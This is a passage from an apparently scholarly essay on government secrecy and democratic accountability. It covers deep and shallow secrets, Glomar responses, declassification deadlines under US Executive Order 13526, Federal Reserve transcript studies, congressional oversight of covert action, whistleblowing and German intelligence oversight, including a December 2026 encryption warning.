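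However, the politician knows a good deal about her trust. She knows that it exists and what the trustee may buy, she can see its total value, and she can end it or take the trustee to court. A law could give citizens some of this knowledge. Suppose it permits the intelligence service to sabotage foreign weapons factories and nothing else. A particular act of sabotage is then no longer a very deep secret, because citizens knew it might happen. The reply succeeds to this extent, but only because citizens have been told what kind of act they are permitting, so it doesn't justify a law that permits any act at all.

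A harder case is a law that describes the sabotage clearly but keeps the results secret for ever. Citizens have authorized the sabotage, but they can't find out whether it works or whether the service has gone on to do other things, so they have no basis for deciding whether to repeal the law. The politician risks mainly her own money, while a majority that gives up Time Three also gives it up for people who voted against the law or were too young to vote. Pozen seems right about unlimited permission, but a limited permission for permanent secrets is not obviously an abdication if somebody else can check that officials respect the limits. Stirnimann requires such a check in *The Publicity Principle and State Secrecy*. He favours a "minimalist" form of publicity, in which the content stays hidden but officials must answer for the decision to conceal it to at least one other party, unaffiliated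 with the authority that made the decision.

Pozen allows that necessity may sometimes excuse a deep secret, for instance in a crisis, if officials admit it as soon as they can. But he does not think this makes the secret democratic.

### When admitting a secret gives it away

Thompson himself accepted that sometimes even general publicity about a policy "would destroy its first-order efficacy". Pozen notes that Thompson gave no examples, and offers an assassination plot as one.

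This objection applies to fewer secrets than one might expect. Officials who hold a private discussion can usually admit that they met. Everyone knows that the justices of the US Supreme Court discuss cases in private conferences, and this doesn't seem to prevent them from reasoning well. Officials can usually also admit to secrecy that protects people's privacy. A tax office can hide each person's records and still publish the rules under which it collects and shares them. The objection is much stronger for operations that depend on surprise.

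One way to avoid giving such an operation away is to "neither confirm nor deny" it. The finance minister's "no comment" gave him away because he used it only when he had something to hide. If he had always refused to answer, traders would have learned nothing from his refusal. Suppose 1,000 people ask the police whether their telephones are tapped, and ten of the telephones are. If the police reassure 990 people and refuse to answer the other ten, those ten will know they are being tapped. The police can prevent this by refusing to answer all 1,000, and can still publish the total number of taps at the end of the year.

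The best-known American case began in 1975, when the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the CIA for records of its attempts to keep a story out of the press. The story concerned the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the agency had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had any such records, a reply lawyers still call a "Glomar response". In 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had to explain this refusal publicly, in as much detail as possible. The ruling resembles second-order publicity, since the CIA could keep secret whether the records existed but had to justify that secrecy in public.

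The formula works best when the public already knows about an activity and is asking only about one instance of it, as with the tapped telephones. It is harder to defend when people are asking whether the government does this kind of thing at all. When Poland refused to confirm or deny that the CIA had run prisons there, Poles had never debated whether their government could host secret prisons, so the refusal concealed the policy itself.

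Officials can also keep refusing to answer after everybody knows the answer. Pozen calls this an open secret. His example is Stalin's Soviet Union, where people knew that certain acts could send them to a labour camp, although there was no published list of those acts. The Party wanted people to be afraid without having to defend the list. A democratic government gets a much milder form of the same advantage when it refuses to discuss a programme that newspapers have already described. Open secrets are extremely shallow on Pozen's scale, so shallowness alone doesn't guarantee accountability.

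Adversaries can also work out a damaging secret from several admissions that are each harmless, which intelligence officers compare to assembling a mosaic. In Pozen's example, the president publicly threatens to use any means necessary to force Prime Minister X out of office if he won't resign. A newspaper might separately report that the government is considering an unspecified covert action against an unnamed leader. Neither statement mentions an assassination, but thousands of readers, and the prime minister's intelligence service, could then list likely targets and methods.

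Pozen considers this a coherent reason for keeping a secret deep, though it has no natural limit, because almost any fact might help somebody assemble a mosaic. Such secrecy also stops citizens and allies from assembling their own mosaics, which might expose a mistake in time to correct it.

Hiding the existence of a secret doesn't always make it safer. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, exposed the Terrorist Surveillance Program by telephoning the *New York Times*. Pozen suggests that officials who object to a deep secret have few colleagues they can raise it with, so they may see no alternative to making it public. This is plausible but hard to test, because researchers can study only the deep secrets that came out and can't tell how those compare with the ones still hidden.

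### Rules that make officials report without being asked

Freedom of information laws are little help against deep secrets, because people must describe a record to request it. Lawsuits have the same weakness, since someone who sues the government needs to know roughly what it did. Pozen therefore prefers rules that require officials to report without being asked. American law already contains many such rules. For example, the president must report to Congress when he gives arms to foreign governments and when he authorizes covert action. Such reports are usually unclassified, though some have a classified annex. They reduce the depth of secrecy most when the law specifies in detail what officials must report and requires them to report it before they act.

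Pozen wants more such rules, and several proposals he collects from other legal scholars concern how officials interpret the law. Neal Katyal would require the president to notify Congress whenever he decides that a treaty does not apply to a conflict. Under that rule, the Bush administration would have had to tell Congress of its decision about the Geneva Conventions, without having to identify any prison or prisoner. Dawn Johnsen and Trevor Morrison would make the attorney general report whenever he reads a statute in a particular way to avoid a conflict with the constitution. These reports are useful because a president's view of his legal powers is often a good guide to how he will act.

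A more ambitious model comes from Sweden, where government departments list their documents, except internal working drafts, in an official register. Officials can still refuse to release a document, but people can see that it exists and ask for it. Pozen suggests that American departments could at least list the types of documents and plans they produce.

Pozen acknowledges that these rules have limits. An official can ignore a reporting requirement and hope that nobody finds out, but he will have broken the law, which gives Congress a stronger case against him if it learns what he did. Legislators can't predict everything that voters will need to know. If they ask for too much, officials and Congress will have more paperwork than they can handle, and if the rules are too strict, they will expose secrets that deserve protection. Reports also tend to be general and to arrive after the decision,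 and outsiders get no chance to object. Pozen would therefore add consultation with members of Congress while a policy is still being developed.

A strict rule would make the assassination plot harder to carry out. Heidi Kitrosser proposes that the president publish a notice whenever he changes or waives a published executive order. One of these orders contains a ban on assassination. A president who waived the ban to target Prime Minister X would have to announce the waiver, and every leader on bad terms with the United States would take precautions. Whether this counts against the rule depends on whether Americans want a president to be able to lift the ban secretly, and they could debate that question years before any plot.

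### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, American officials disclosed that they were keeping a secret about encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), a report for the news site The Record, describes a joint statement by the NSA and two other agencies. The agencies said that AI companies had told the government of recent discoveries that affected the security of some cryptographic systems in use, and that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

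The agencies did not name the affected systems or explain the discoveries. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, said he was surprised to see such a warning from the NSA and called it "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

Many people misunderstood the agencies' warnings. Two days earlier, the AI company Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which underlies some of the new post-quantum standards, and it was unclear whether the agencies were referring to this research. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

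Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cleared up part of the confusion the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, concerned other algorithms now in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's research. Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

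By Pozen's measures this was a shallow secret. Anyone who followed the news knew it existed and roughly what it concerned. AI companies and agencies in two countries knew more, and the public learned of it while organizations still had time to change their systems. People could also argue about the official response. Britain, for example, kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, and a critic could ask why a new threat had not brought the date forward.

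The officials gave enough detail for people to act, since an organization can begin the switch without knowing which algorithm is weak. Naming the algorithm would have helped its users set priorities, but it would also have told hostile codebreakers where to look. Some of them were presumably already trying to piece the answer together from what had been disclosed. The NSA had told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, and Whitehouse had ruled out Anthropic's research. But the NSA did not say that any method on its list was broken, and it had never approved those methods for its most sensitive networks. The list may therefore reveal nothing about the discovery.

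Officials gave reasons for the switch, and eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publicly supported it, ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) reports. But officials said much less about why they were withholding the details. When journalists asked Whitehouse who had made the discovery and why the details were not public, he replied that those questions were "for NSA".

One good reason for the secrecy may be that attackers could exploit the weakness before everyone had switched. The NSA hinted at this when it said that the companies had worked with the government to "responsibly disclose" the discoveries. In computer security, the phrase usually means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else. But the NSA also breaks foreign codes, so it could have a second motive for not saying which systems are weak. Citizens can't judge between these explanations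 from a hint. The agency could state its reason, name the officials who approved the secrecy and say when they will review it, without identifying the algorithm.

British citizens are in a worse position than Americans, because they have no vote over the officials who run the NSA. Their own agency confirmed that the discovery was valid, which gave the public a second opinion about the threat. But it had learned of the discovery from the NSA through classified channels, and it left the NSA to explain the secrecy. The British agency therefore did not provide the independent review of the decision to conceal that Stirnimann has in mind.

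## Time limits and later disclosure

The agencies that issued the encryption warning in December 2026 did not say when they would name the affected systems. They could have promised to do so once users had switched to safer ones. Citizens would have learned nothing more about the weakness that day, but the officials keeping the secret would have known that people would eventually check whether the secrecy was necessary.

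### What a time limit adds

Abazi (2015), in *Secrecy and oversight in the European Union*, observes that secrecy can protect officials from interference while they act and from scrutiny afterwards. Police planning an arrest need to keep the plan from the suspect, but only until they make the arrest. If the secrecy has a time limit, they can act without interference and still face scrutiny later.

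Suppose a legislature allows the police to infiltrate gangs, and requires them to publish the file on each operation ten years after it ends, with the informers' names removed. A commander deciding whether an undercover officer may join a burglary to protect his cover knows that journalists will one day read her reasons. If the files show that most operations led to no convictions, the legislature can tighten the rules for later ones. The police also have to keep the files, which they might otherwise shred when an operation closes.

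Setting the disclosure date in advance also makes it harder for officials to release only good news. Abazi describes this as selective disclosure, in which officials publish what makes a programme look successful, when it suits them, and outsiders cannot check the rest. The ten-year rule requires the police to publish their failures and successes on the same schedule.

A release at what Pozen calls Time Three cannot replace public debate at Time One because, as Abazi argues, citizens can deliberate about a decision only if they know something about it beforehand.

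### What later disclosure depends on

Later disclosure requires a record that survives and contains what mattered. A commander who expects publication may give her orders by telephone to avoid leaving a written record. Officials may resist keeping records even where the law requires it. In *Presidential Records are Public Records* (2026), the campaign group American Oversight accuses the Trump administration of trying to evade the Presidential Records Act, and describes asking a federal appeals court to stop it.

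Someone outside the agency must also be able to compel release, because otherwise the agency can ignore the deadline. Officials can weaken this power by exempting records from it. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) describes a proposed law that would let the US defense secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information". Declassification deadlines would not apply to these records, which were never classified.

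Whether the remaining conditions are met depends mostly on how long disclosure is delayed. It must still be possible to hold the officials accountable. After ten years the commander may still be serving, or at least care about her reputation, but after fifty she is probably dead. The public must also still be able to act on what it learns. If the police are still infiltrating gangs under the same law, voters can demand a better one, but if the programme ended decades ago, they have little left to change. Finally, the harm must be repairable. If an undercover officer helped to wrongly convict a man, a court can free and compensate him, but it can do nothing for a man the officer shot dead.

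Disclosure can still be useful when some of these conditions are not met. The dead man's family gains no remedy from the file, but the commander may lose her job over it and the legislature may forbid the tactic that killed him. But if the record is missing or nobody can force its release, the other conditions hardly matter.

### Fixed dates, events, reviews and renewals

A fixed date is the easiest limit to enforce, because anyone can tell when it has passed. But officials have to guess how long the information will stay dangerous. An informer may still be in danger after ten years, while the plan of a raid is usually harmless the day after the raid.

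Tying release to an event can fit the reason for secrecy better. An agency might promise to name a weak encryption system when its last important user has replaced it. But someone has to decide whether the event has happened, and a vague event such as "the end of the threat" may never come. Even after the encryption system has been replaced, a spy who recorded messages years earlier could use the announcement to start reading them.

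With periodic review, officials reconsider the secret every few years and can take account of what has changed. But the reviewers usually work for the agency that wants the secret kept, and if they do nothing, it stays secret, whereas a fixed date would open the file without any action from them.

Many systems compromise by setting a disclosure date and letting officials extend it. This protects an informer who is still in danger, but the extensions can add up. If an agency closes a file for ten years and renews the closure five times, the file stays closed for sixty years, even though no official decided it should be closed that long. It therefore matters a great deal whether the agency has to persuade someone else before each renewal.

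### The American rules in 2026

The United States uses all of these methods. President Obama set out the current system in *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government, confirmed in August 2026 that this order still sets the rules (*Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*).

An official who classifies information must choose a date or event for its release. The order then sets a series of deadlines, of which the later ones apply to records of permanent historical value:

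| Age of the record | What happens by default | What can keep it classified |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | It loses its classification, if the official could not settle on an earlier date or event | The official judged it sensitive enough to need up to 25 years |
| 25 years | It loses its classification, even if nobody has reviewed it | The agency head exempts it under one of nine headings, such as codebreaking or active war plans |
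| 50 years | It loses its classification | It would identify a human source or reveal key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, or the case is "extraordinary" |
| 75 years | It loses its classification | The agency proposes a further exemption and an appeals panel approves it |

The order says that "No information may remain classified indefinitely", but it sets no maximum period. To keep information classified beyond 75 years, an agency has to name a new date or event for declassification and get the panel's approval, and nothing in the order stops it from asking again. Agencies do use the exemptions, and on 3 August 2026 ISOO (2026) issued a new list of those the panel had approved at 25, 50 and 75 years.

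Under a less noticed provision, records that officials judge to have no permanent historical value can stay classified until the agency is due to destroy them, so the public may never see them. The officials who make this judgement therefore also decide which records citizens can eventually use to assess the government.

Each classified document must identify the official who classified it, by name and position or by a personal identifier, and give a short reason. Outsiders can read this label only after the document is released, when it helps them trace the decision to a person. The order also forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to avoid embarrassment.

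People who don't want to wait can ask an agency to review a particular document. If it refuses, they can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a body of senior officials and experts whose decisions only the president can overturn. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted that the order strengthened this panel by ending the intelligence agencies' power to veto its decisions.

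The panel is slow, largely because agencies miss their deadlines. In August 2026 it had more than 1,200 appeals waiting, and more than half were there for that reason. If an agency doesn't answer a request within a year, the requester can go to the panel, but under procedures that ISOO (2026) issued that month, the panel may send the case back and give the agency another year. Someone could therefore wait over two years without even an initial answer.

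Getting secret records released can take great persistence. On the 25th anniversary of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government published a 7,000-word summary of presidential intelligence briefings on al-Qaida and related subjects from the three years before the attacks. It also released the official commission of inquiry's interviews with former officials, including the CIA director George Tenet. The releases followed almost two decades of lobbying by the Public Interest Declassification Board, according to its *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026). The board, an official advisory body with much more influence than an ordinary citizen, had appealed to the panel for the summary in 2022 and written to the president in June 2026.

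Part of the delay comes from the rule that each agency must approve the release of its own information. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* explains that the National Archives may have to send a file it holds to several agencies in turn. The institute also reports that in 2017 officials made 58,501 original classification decisions and applied such decisions to other documents about 49 million times, or roughly 840 times per original decision. ISOO has published no government-wide count since, so the public has no recent figure for how many secrets the deadlines cover.

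The order does fairly well on openness under Thompson's test, because anyone can read the rules and argue about them. But apart from nuclear secrets, which a 1954 statute covers, the system rests almost entirely on a president's order. Another president could replace that order without a vote in Congress, including the deadlines for records that are already classified. The Knight Institute wants Congress to write the rules into law, which would make them harder to change and give voters' representatives a part in approving them.

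### The Constitutional Convention of 1787

The delegates who drafted the US constitution in Philadelphia agreed at the start not to reveal what anyone said. When they finished, they set no date for publishing their records. One delegate, Rufus King, suggested destroying the official journal. After the secretary had burned the loose papers, the convention's journal went to George Washington, who was to keep it until the new Congress decided what to do with it.

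Congress had the journal of the Constitutional Convention printed in 1819. It recorded motions and votes, but few arguments. James Madison's notes gave the fullest account of the arguments, but he revised them for years and they were not published until 1840, after every delegate had died.

This arrangement was poor by the standards of later disclosure, but the secrecy did little damage to citizens' control over the result. Voters could reject a clause without knowing who had proposed it, because the delegates published the whole constitution as soon as they had signed it, and elected state conventions debated it before it took effect.

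They did lose some understanding of the bargains behind the text. In 1844 the abolitionist Wendell Phillips used Madison's notes to argue that the delegates had knowingly made a deal to protect slavery. Slavery was still legal, so his readers could act on this, but they could no longer question the delegates, and many of the people who had suffered from the deal were also dead.

### Transcripts at the Federal Reserve

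The convention doesn't show how the delegates would have behaved if they had expected publication within a few years. Better evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its members are the governors in Washington and the presidents of the regional reserve banks.

Staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that typed transcripts of the tapes were in the archives. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and future ones after five years. Researchers could then compare what members said when they thought nobody would read their words with what they said once they knew the transcripts would be published.

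Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". He thought members changed their minds in meetings because they could try out half-formed ideas. Meade and Stasavage (2008) tested a version of this fear in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*. They modelled committee members who care about their professional reputations, then compiled a dataset of the disagreements members voiced in meetings, which are much more common than votes against the chairman. They found that the decision to publish transcripts made members less willing to voice dissent. In a summary for the policy site VoxEU, they add that off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions were frequent before the change and prepared statements became more common after it.

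Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for benefits of transparency as well as costs. Someone who expects experts to read her remarks has a reason to prepare them better, which economists call the discipline effect. She also has a reason not to stand out in case she is wrong, which they call conformity. To separate the two effects, Hansen and colleagues used software that sorts the words in a transcript into topics to measure how wide a range of topics each member discussed and how much each relied on figures.

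Meetings after 1993 were less interactive, more scripted and more quantitative. The transcripts may not have caused this, because the economy was also changing and gave members different things to discuss. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with veterans. Observers already have a settled opinion of a veteran, so one more transcript should matter more to a newcomer's reputation. Suppose that after 1993 newcomers cite six more figures per meeting and veterans four more. Changes in the economy should affect both groups, so the difference of two figures is a better estimate of the transcripts' effect. It is probably too low, since it leaves out any effect the transcripts had on both groups alike.

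They found both effects, in different parts of the meeting. In the opening discussion of the economy, which members prepare for, newcomers used more figures and covered a wider range of topics. In the later debate about what to do, which is more spontaneous, newcomers interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less language of disagreement.

Hansen and colleagues then tried to work out whether discipline or conformity had the stronger effect. They scored each member's influence by whether colleagues took up the topics that the member had raised, using a method similar to Google's for ranking web pages. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, especially over Greenspan, which suggests that they were bringing more useful information. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity. Influence over Greenspan mattered because the committee's decisions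 have historically stayed very close to what the chair wants, as the University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) explains. But the score measures which topics members talked about, so it can't show whether the committee set the right interest rate.

Calomiris (2020) reports that regional presidents dissented in formal votes 241 times from 1957 to 2013, and governors 208 times. Governors cast only four of the 76 dissents after 1993. Their rate fell from about five and a half dissents a year to one every five years, while the presidents' rate fell only from about 4.6 a year to 3.6. The transcripts exposed both groups equally, so they can't fully explain why the governors nearly stopped dissenting. Calomiris thinks the committee now settles potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. If so, part of the debate has moved to conversations that nobody transcribes, like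 the commander's telephone orders.

### From interest rates to national security

The Federal Reserve studies show that a release five years away is close enough to change how senior officials work. They also show a drawback, since people who prepare more carefully may challenge each other less. This could be serious in a security agency, where a junior analyst's half-formed objection to the evidence for a war may be what others in the meeting most need to hear.

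But central bankers are unusually easy to judge. The public sees the interest rate immediately and learns about inflation and unemployment within months, so a transcript only adds who argued for what. With a covert operation, the public may not know that a decision was made. Central bankers also have an expert audience of economists and investors, some of whom may want to hire them. An intelligence officer's next employer may be another secret agency, which might admire conduct that would shock the public.

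The studies also measured how people talk in meetings, not whether they commit crimes. Evidence that a banker brings more statistics when she expects an audience is a weak basis for predicting whether the same expectation would deter an interrogator from torture.

The length of the delay may be the largest difference. Suppose an official gives a future embarrassment 10 per cent less weight for every year he has to wait for it. Embarrassment in five years then has 59 per cent of the weight it would have today. At 25 years, the American deadline for historical records, it has about 7 per cent, and at 50 years about 0.5 per cent. The figures will vary from person to person, and some officials care a great deal about what historians will write. Still, results from a five-year delay are weak evidence that a 25-year delay would have a similar effect.

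### Blame without remedy

A critic could say that later disclosure lets people assign blame when it is too late to help anyone. Readers of the presidential briefings released in 2026 can judge whether Bill Clinton and George W. Bush took the warnings about al-Qaida seriously enough, but they can't vote against either man or save the people who died.

The usual reply is that later disclosure mainly works before the release, by making officials more careful about what they approve. A taxpayer who expects an audit in three years is more careful with this year's return, even if the audit never happens. If the commander rejects the burglary because she doesn't want to defend it in ten years, the rule has protected the homeowner without anyone opening a file. The release itself also helps people whom similar operations could still harm, as long as the police are still running them and the legislature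 can stop them.

This reply is convincing for short delays and for practices that continue. It is weaker for an official who believes that history will vindicate him, since he can look forward to publication. Fear of blame also doesn't always improve officials' decisions. An official who expects the public to forgive an unnecessary wiretap more readily than a missed bomb plot has a reason to tap more telephones.

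When a decision can't be undone, later disclosure can offer the people harmed by the decision almost nothing except deterrence. Deterrence is also weakest for the secrets that governments keep longest. An official who retires in five years has little to fear from a file that opens in fifty, unless somebody can read it while he is still in office.

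## Oversight by people bound to secrecy

Democracies let certain people read secret files immediately, on citizens' behalf, on condition that they don't reveal what they learn. These overseers may be legislators, judges or inspectors general (officials who investigate misconduct from inside the government).

Oversight in secret suits decisions that can't be undone better than later disclosure does, but citizens have to trust the overseers as well as the officials. Suppose the client in Mokrosinska's stockbroker example agrees not to see her broker's trades. She could ask for the full list in ten years, or hire an accountant who inspects the trades every month and promises not to describe them to her. The accountant may catch a reckless plan before it ruins her, which the list can't do. But she could use the list to judge the broker herself, whereas she would have to trust the accountant,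 whose work she can't see either.

### American law on covert action

Until the mid-1970s, the US Congress mostly trusted the intelligence agencies to regulate themselves. The Senate set up its intelligence committee in 1976, and the House set up its own in 1977. The Congressional Research Service paper *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* connects this change to press reports that the CIA had spied on Americans.

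The law on covert action, the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, is public. It defines covert action as government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The definition excludes intelligence gathering and traditional diplomatic or military activities.

Suppose the president wants the CIA to secretly finance an opposition newspaper in another country. He must first sign a written "finding" that the action is necessary for identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. The finding has to name the agencies taking part, and it can't authorize anything that violates the Constitution or a statute. In an emergency the president can decide first, but he must put the finding in writing within 48 hours. The finding is secret, and the president then has to notify Congress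 in one of these ways:

| Type of notice | When the president may use it | Who learns of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | By default | Both intelligence committees, before the action begins |
| Limited | In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" | Eight congressional leaders and any others the president adds, with written reasons for the limit |
| Delayed | If he has given neither of the other notices | Both committees, "in a timely fashion", with reasons for the delay |

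The eight, known as the Gang of Eight, are the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. If only they see the finding, the president must still tell the other committee members that it exists and give them a general description. After 180 days he must either show those members the finding or explain to the eight why the limit is still essential. He can keep the limit in place by repeating that explanation every 180 days, much as an agency can keep renewing the closure of a file.

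The committees can request documents, including the legal basis for the action, but agencies can withhold "exceptionally sensitive matters". The committees also have no veto, because under another section of the U.S. Code an activity can start without their approval. They can object in private or try to persuade Congress not to fund the activity.

The statute provides second-order publicity about the general practice. Citizens can find out that their government conducts covert action, who must approve it and which legislators are told about it. They can also argue about its limits, such as the ban on covert action intended to influence American politics or media. But the reasons a president must give are so broad that they could cover either a subsidy to a newspaper or a shipment of arms to rebels.

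Individual findings get no such publicity. The public doesn't learn that the president has signed one, why he is concealing the action, or whether anyone in Congress objected. Committee members left out of a limited notice get something like second-order publicity, since they learn that there is a finding and roughly what it concerns. The eight leaders learn the content but must keep it secret.

### The published total of the intelligence budget

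The intelligence budget is also partly public. Since 2007 the director of national intelligence has had to publish the total that Congress appropriates for the National Intelligence Program, as the commission on the September 11 attacks had recommended (ODNI, *IC Budget*). *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025) gives the total for the 2025 fiscal year as $73.3 billion and rules out releasing any other classified figures.

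Military intelligence has a separate budget. The defense secretary publishes its total too, although no statute requires it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The administration requested $33.6 billion for fiscal year 2026. Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated $30.9 billion. Citizens can see the $2.7 billion difference, but they can't find out which programmes account for it.

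Voters can use the totals to ask whether the country spends too much on intelligence overall, but not whether a particular satellite or covert action is worth its cost. That question falls to Congress, which puts its detailed instructions in a classified annex to the annual intelligence bill. Most members never see the annex, according to War on the Rocks, and even the committees' small staffs are divided, so the people allowed to study the NSA's most sensitive work may not be the ones allowed to study the CIA's.

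### Why citizens can't judge the overseers

In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar developed an objection to secret oversight that he first raised in a 2007 article. Overseers depend on the executive for information, and because they also work in secret, citizens can't tell whether they are doing their job.

The Iran-Contra affair illustrates this dependence. In 1986 the CIA's director, William Casey, agreed to notify the Senate intelligence committee before any operation supplied significant military equipment for the first time. The Congressional Research Service (2006) notes that the agreement reportedly came several months after President Reagan had signed a finding that authorized secret missile transfers to Iran. Reagan had not told the committee about the finding, so its members negotiated over future notices without knowing about the transfers he had already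 authorized.

The executive can also punish overseers by telling them less. In a 2003 lecture, the journalist Barton Gellman described how President George W. Bush had briefly cut off all information to the intelligence committees because he was angry about a leak. The committees' leaders apologized, although it was far from clear that the committees were responsible.

Sagar defends the president's right to withhold some information from Congress, even though full disclosure would be an obvious remedy. A president may have a good reason to hide a delicate diplomatic manoeuvre from a talkative legislator, for example. Sagar also considers letting a court or a panel of experts decide what Congress may see, but he doubts that they would know enough about politics to distinguish such a manoeuvre from a cover-up. They would also disagree about how to weigh the risk of a leak against the value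 of wider participation, and no neutral method can settle that.

Third, the power of even a well-informed panel would tempt politicians to fill it with allies, and citizens who can't read its reasoning couldn't tell whether this had happened. Sagar's example is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews surveillance requests in secret. After Snowden revealed that the court had approved some of the NSA's operations, critics questioned its legitimacy.

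The objection applies even if no overseer is corrupt. Suppose a committee hears about ten covert actions in a year and objects to none of them. Its members may have examined each one carefully and found it sensible, or they may have barely read the papers. Citizens can't tell which, because they see nothing in either case. If the second step of Thompson's argument is right, and citizens can't hold officials to account for what they know nothing about, then they can't hold overseers to account for secret oversight either.

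There is reason to suspect that overseers are often too lenient. Abazi observes that institutions tend to adapt their behaviour to the secret-keepers they depend on for access. A 2013 New Statesman review of Sagar's book explains that even rival parties may cooperate in a cover-up, because a scandal leads to demands for more oversight, which would restrict the next government too. The political scientist Amy Zegart blames Congress itself for many of its failures, especially its limited expertise and its weak control over intelligence spending. She argues that electoral incentives help explain both.

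But a lack of visible objections is poor evidence that oversight has failed. The surveillance court approves nearly all the requests it receives, and critics call it a rubber stamp. Pozen replies that the court often requires changes before it approves a request, and that agencies prepare their requests more carefully because they expect a judge to read them. We can't tell from the approval rate whether the court accepts anything or deters officials from making requests it would refuse. This defends the court against the charge that it is useless, but it also supports Sagar's point that the public can't tell whether the court works.

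### Leaks and whistleblowers

Sagar concludes that unauthorized disclosures are the main way for citizens and lawmakers to learn of concealed wrongdoing. In a review of the book, Aftergood (2014), who directed a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, sets out Sagar's conditions for a justified disclosure:

- It reveals an abuse of public authority.
- It rests on clear and convincing evidence.
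- It doesn't threaten public safety disproportionately.
- It is as limited as possible in scope and scale.
- The person making it does so publicly.

The last condition lets the public consider the whistleblower's motives, which it can't do with an anonymous source. Sagar waives it for gross wrongdoing, such as the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, because officials who fear retaliation might otherwise stay silent. He calls his conclusion "bitter medicine". Officials can also leak to mislead people or damage a rival, and the public often can't tell which leaks to believe.

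Aftergood thinks Snowden met most, and perhaps all, of these conditions. Snowden gave his name and supplied official documents, and many people considered the bulk collection of telephone records an abuse. But intelligence officials disputed whether the harm was proportionate, and Snowden had released much more than the documents about telephone records. Aftergood is also troubled that Snowden fled the country instead of defending his actions in court, which Sagar's conditions don't require.

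The historical record supports part of Sagar's case. Americans learned of the CIA's secret prisons, the Terrorist Surveillance Program and the NSA's bulk collection from the press, and the intelligence committees were themselves set up after press reports. However, this record may make leaks look more effective than oversight, because when a senator privately talks the CIA out of a bad programme, the public never hears of the programme or the objection.

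Leaks also pose a democratic problem. Like an official who conceals a policy, a leaker decides alone what the public should know, without authorization from voters. Newspapers can add some judgement to the leaker's. Gellman describes how the *Washington Post* routinely consulted the responsible agency before publishing anything classified, and sometimes agreed to omit details. He admits that journalists aren't trained to weigh security risks and don't answer to anyone for the consequences. But he doesn't think any institution can be trusted to choose what people ought to know, so he prefers a contest in which the government tries to keep secrets and reporters try to uncover them.

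Pozen is less willing to rely on that contest, since leaks have been "too unreliable, partial, and belated". Both views seem partly right. Leaks can expose a failure that overseers missed or tolerated, but a government can't plan on them, because each one depends on somebody with access to the secret being willing to risk a career or prison.

### Giving the opposition a seat

Opposition politicians gain more than government supporters from catching ministers in an abuse, so a parliament could reserve seats for them on its oversight committee and rotate the chair among the parties. Scheppele, who first distinguished deep from shallow secrets, has cited Germany as an example.

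Germany's experience suggests that overseers need information as well as motivation. Its Parliamentary Control Panel can demand files, interview intelligence staff and visit their offices (Bundestag, *Parliamentary Control Panel*). After Snowden's disclosures in 2013, the panel held dozens of closed meetings with senior officials of the BND, the foreign intelligence service. Yet neither the government nor the BND told parliament the details of their cooperation with the NSA, according to Daily Sabah (2015). In April 2015 *Der Spiegel* reported that the BND had helped the NSA monitor French politicians and companies.

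A parliamentary inquiry then asked for the NSA's "selectors", the search terms behind this monitoring. The government let an appointed expert examine them instead. The German constitutional court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2016) ruled that the expert's report did not satisfy the inquiry's right to evidence. But it also ruled that the government's interest in secrecy outweighed that right, so the inquiry could not see the lists.

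The opposition can also have very few seats on the panel. Table.Media's *Intelligence service reform* (2026) reported that the Green politician Konstantin von Notz represented the opposition there in February 2026. osna.fm's *Constitutional Expert Questions Exclusion of Left MP from Intelligence Oversight Committee* counts five members from the governing parties beside him. One critic is better than none, but if he is outvoted, he can't tell the public what the vote was about.

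### Passing information through several stages

In *Congressional Oversight of National Security Activities*, the legal scholar Heidi Kitrosser (2008) proposes better rules for what she calls information funnels, which send sensitive information to a few committees or members instead of the whole Congress. Congress has the constitutional authority to set these rules. A funnel could have several stages. Eight leaders might hear of a covert action first, then the full committees, then other committees whose work it affects. Each later stage gives people who took no part in the earlier discussion a chance to object.

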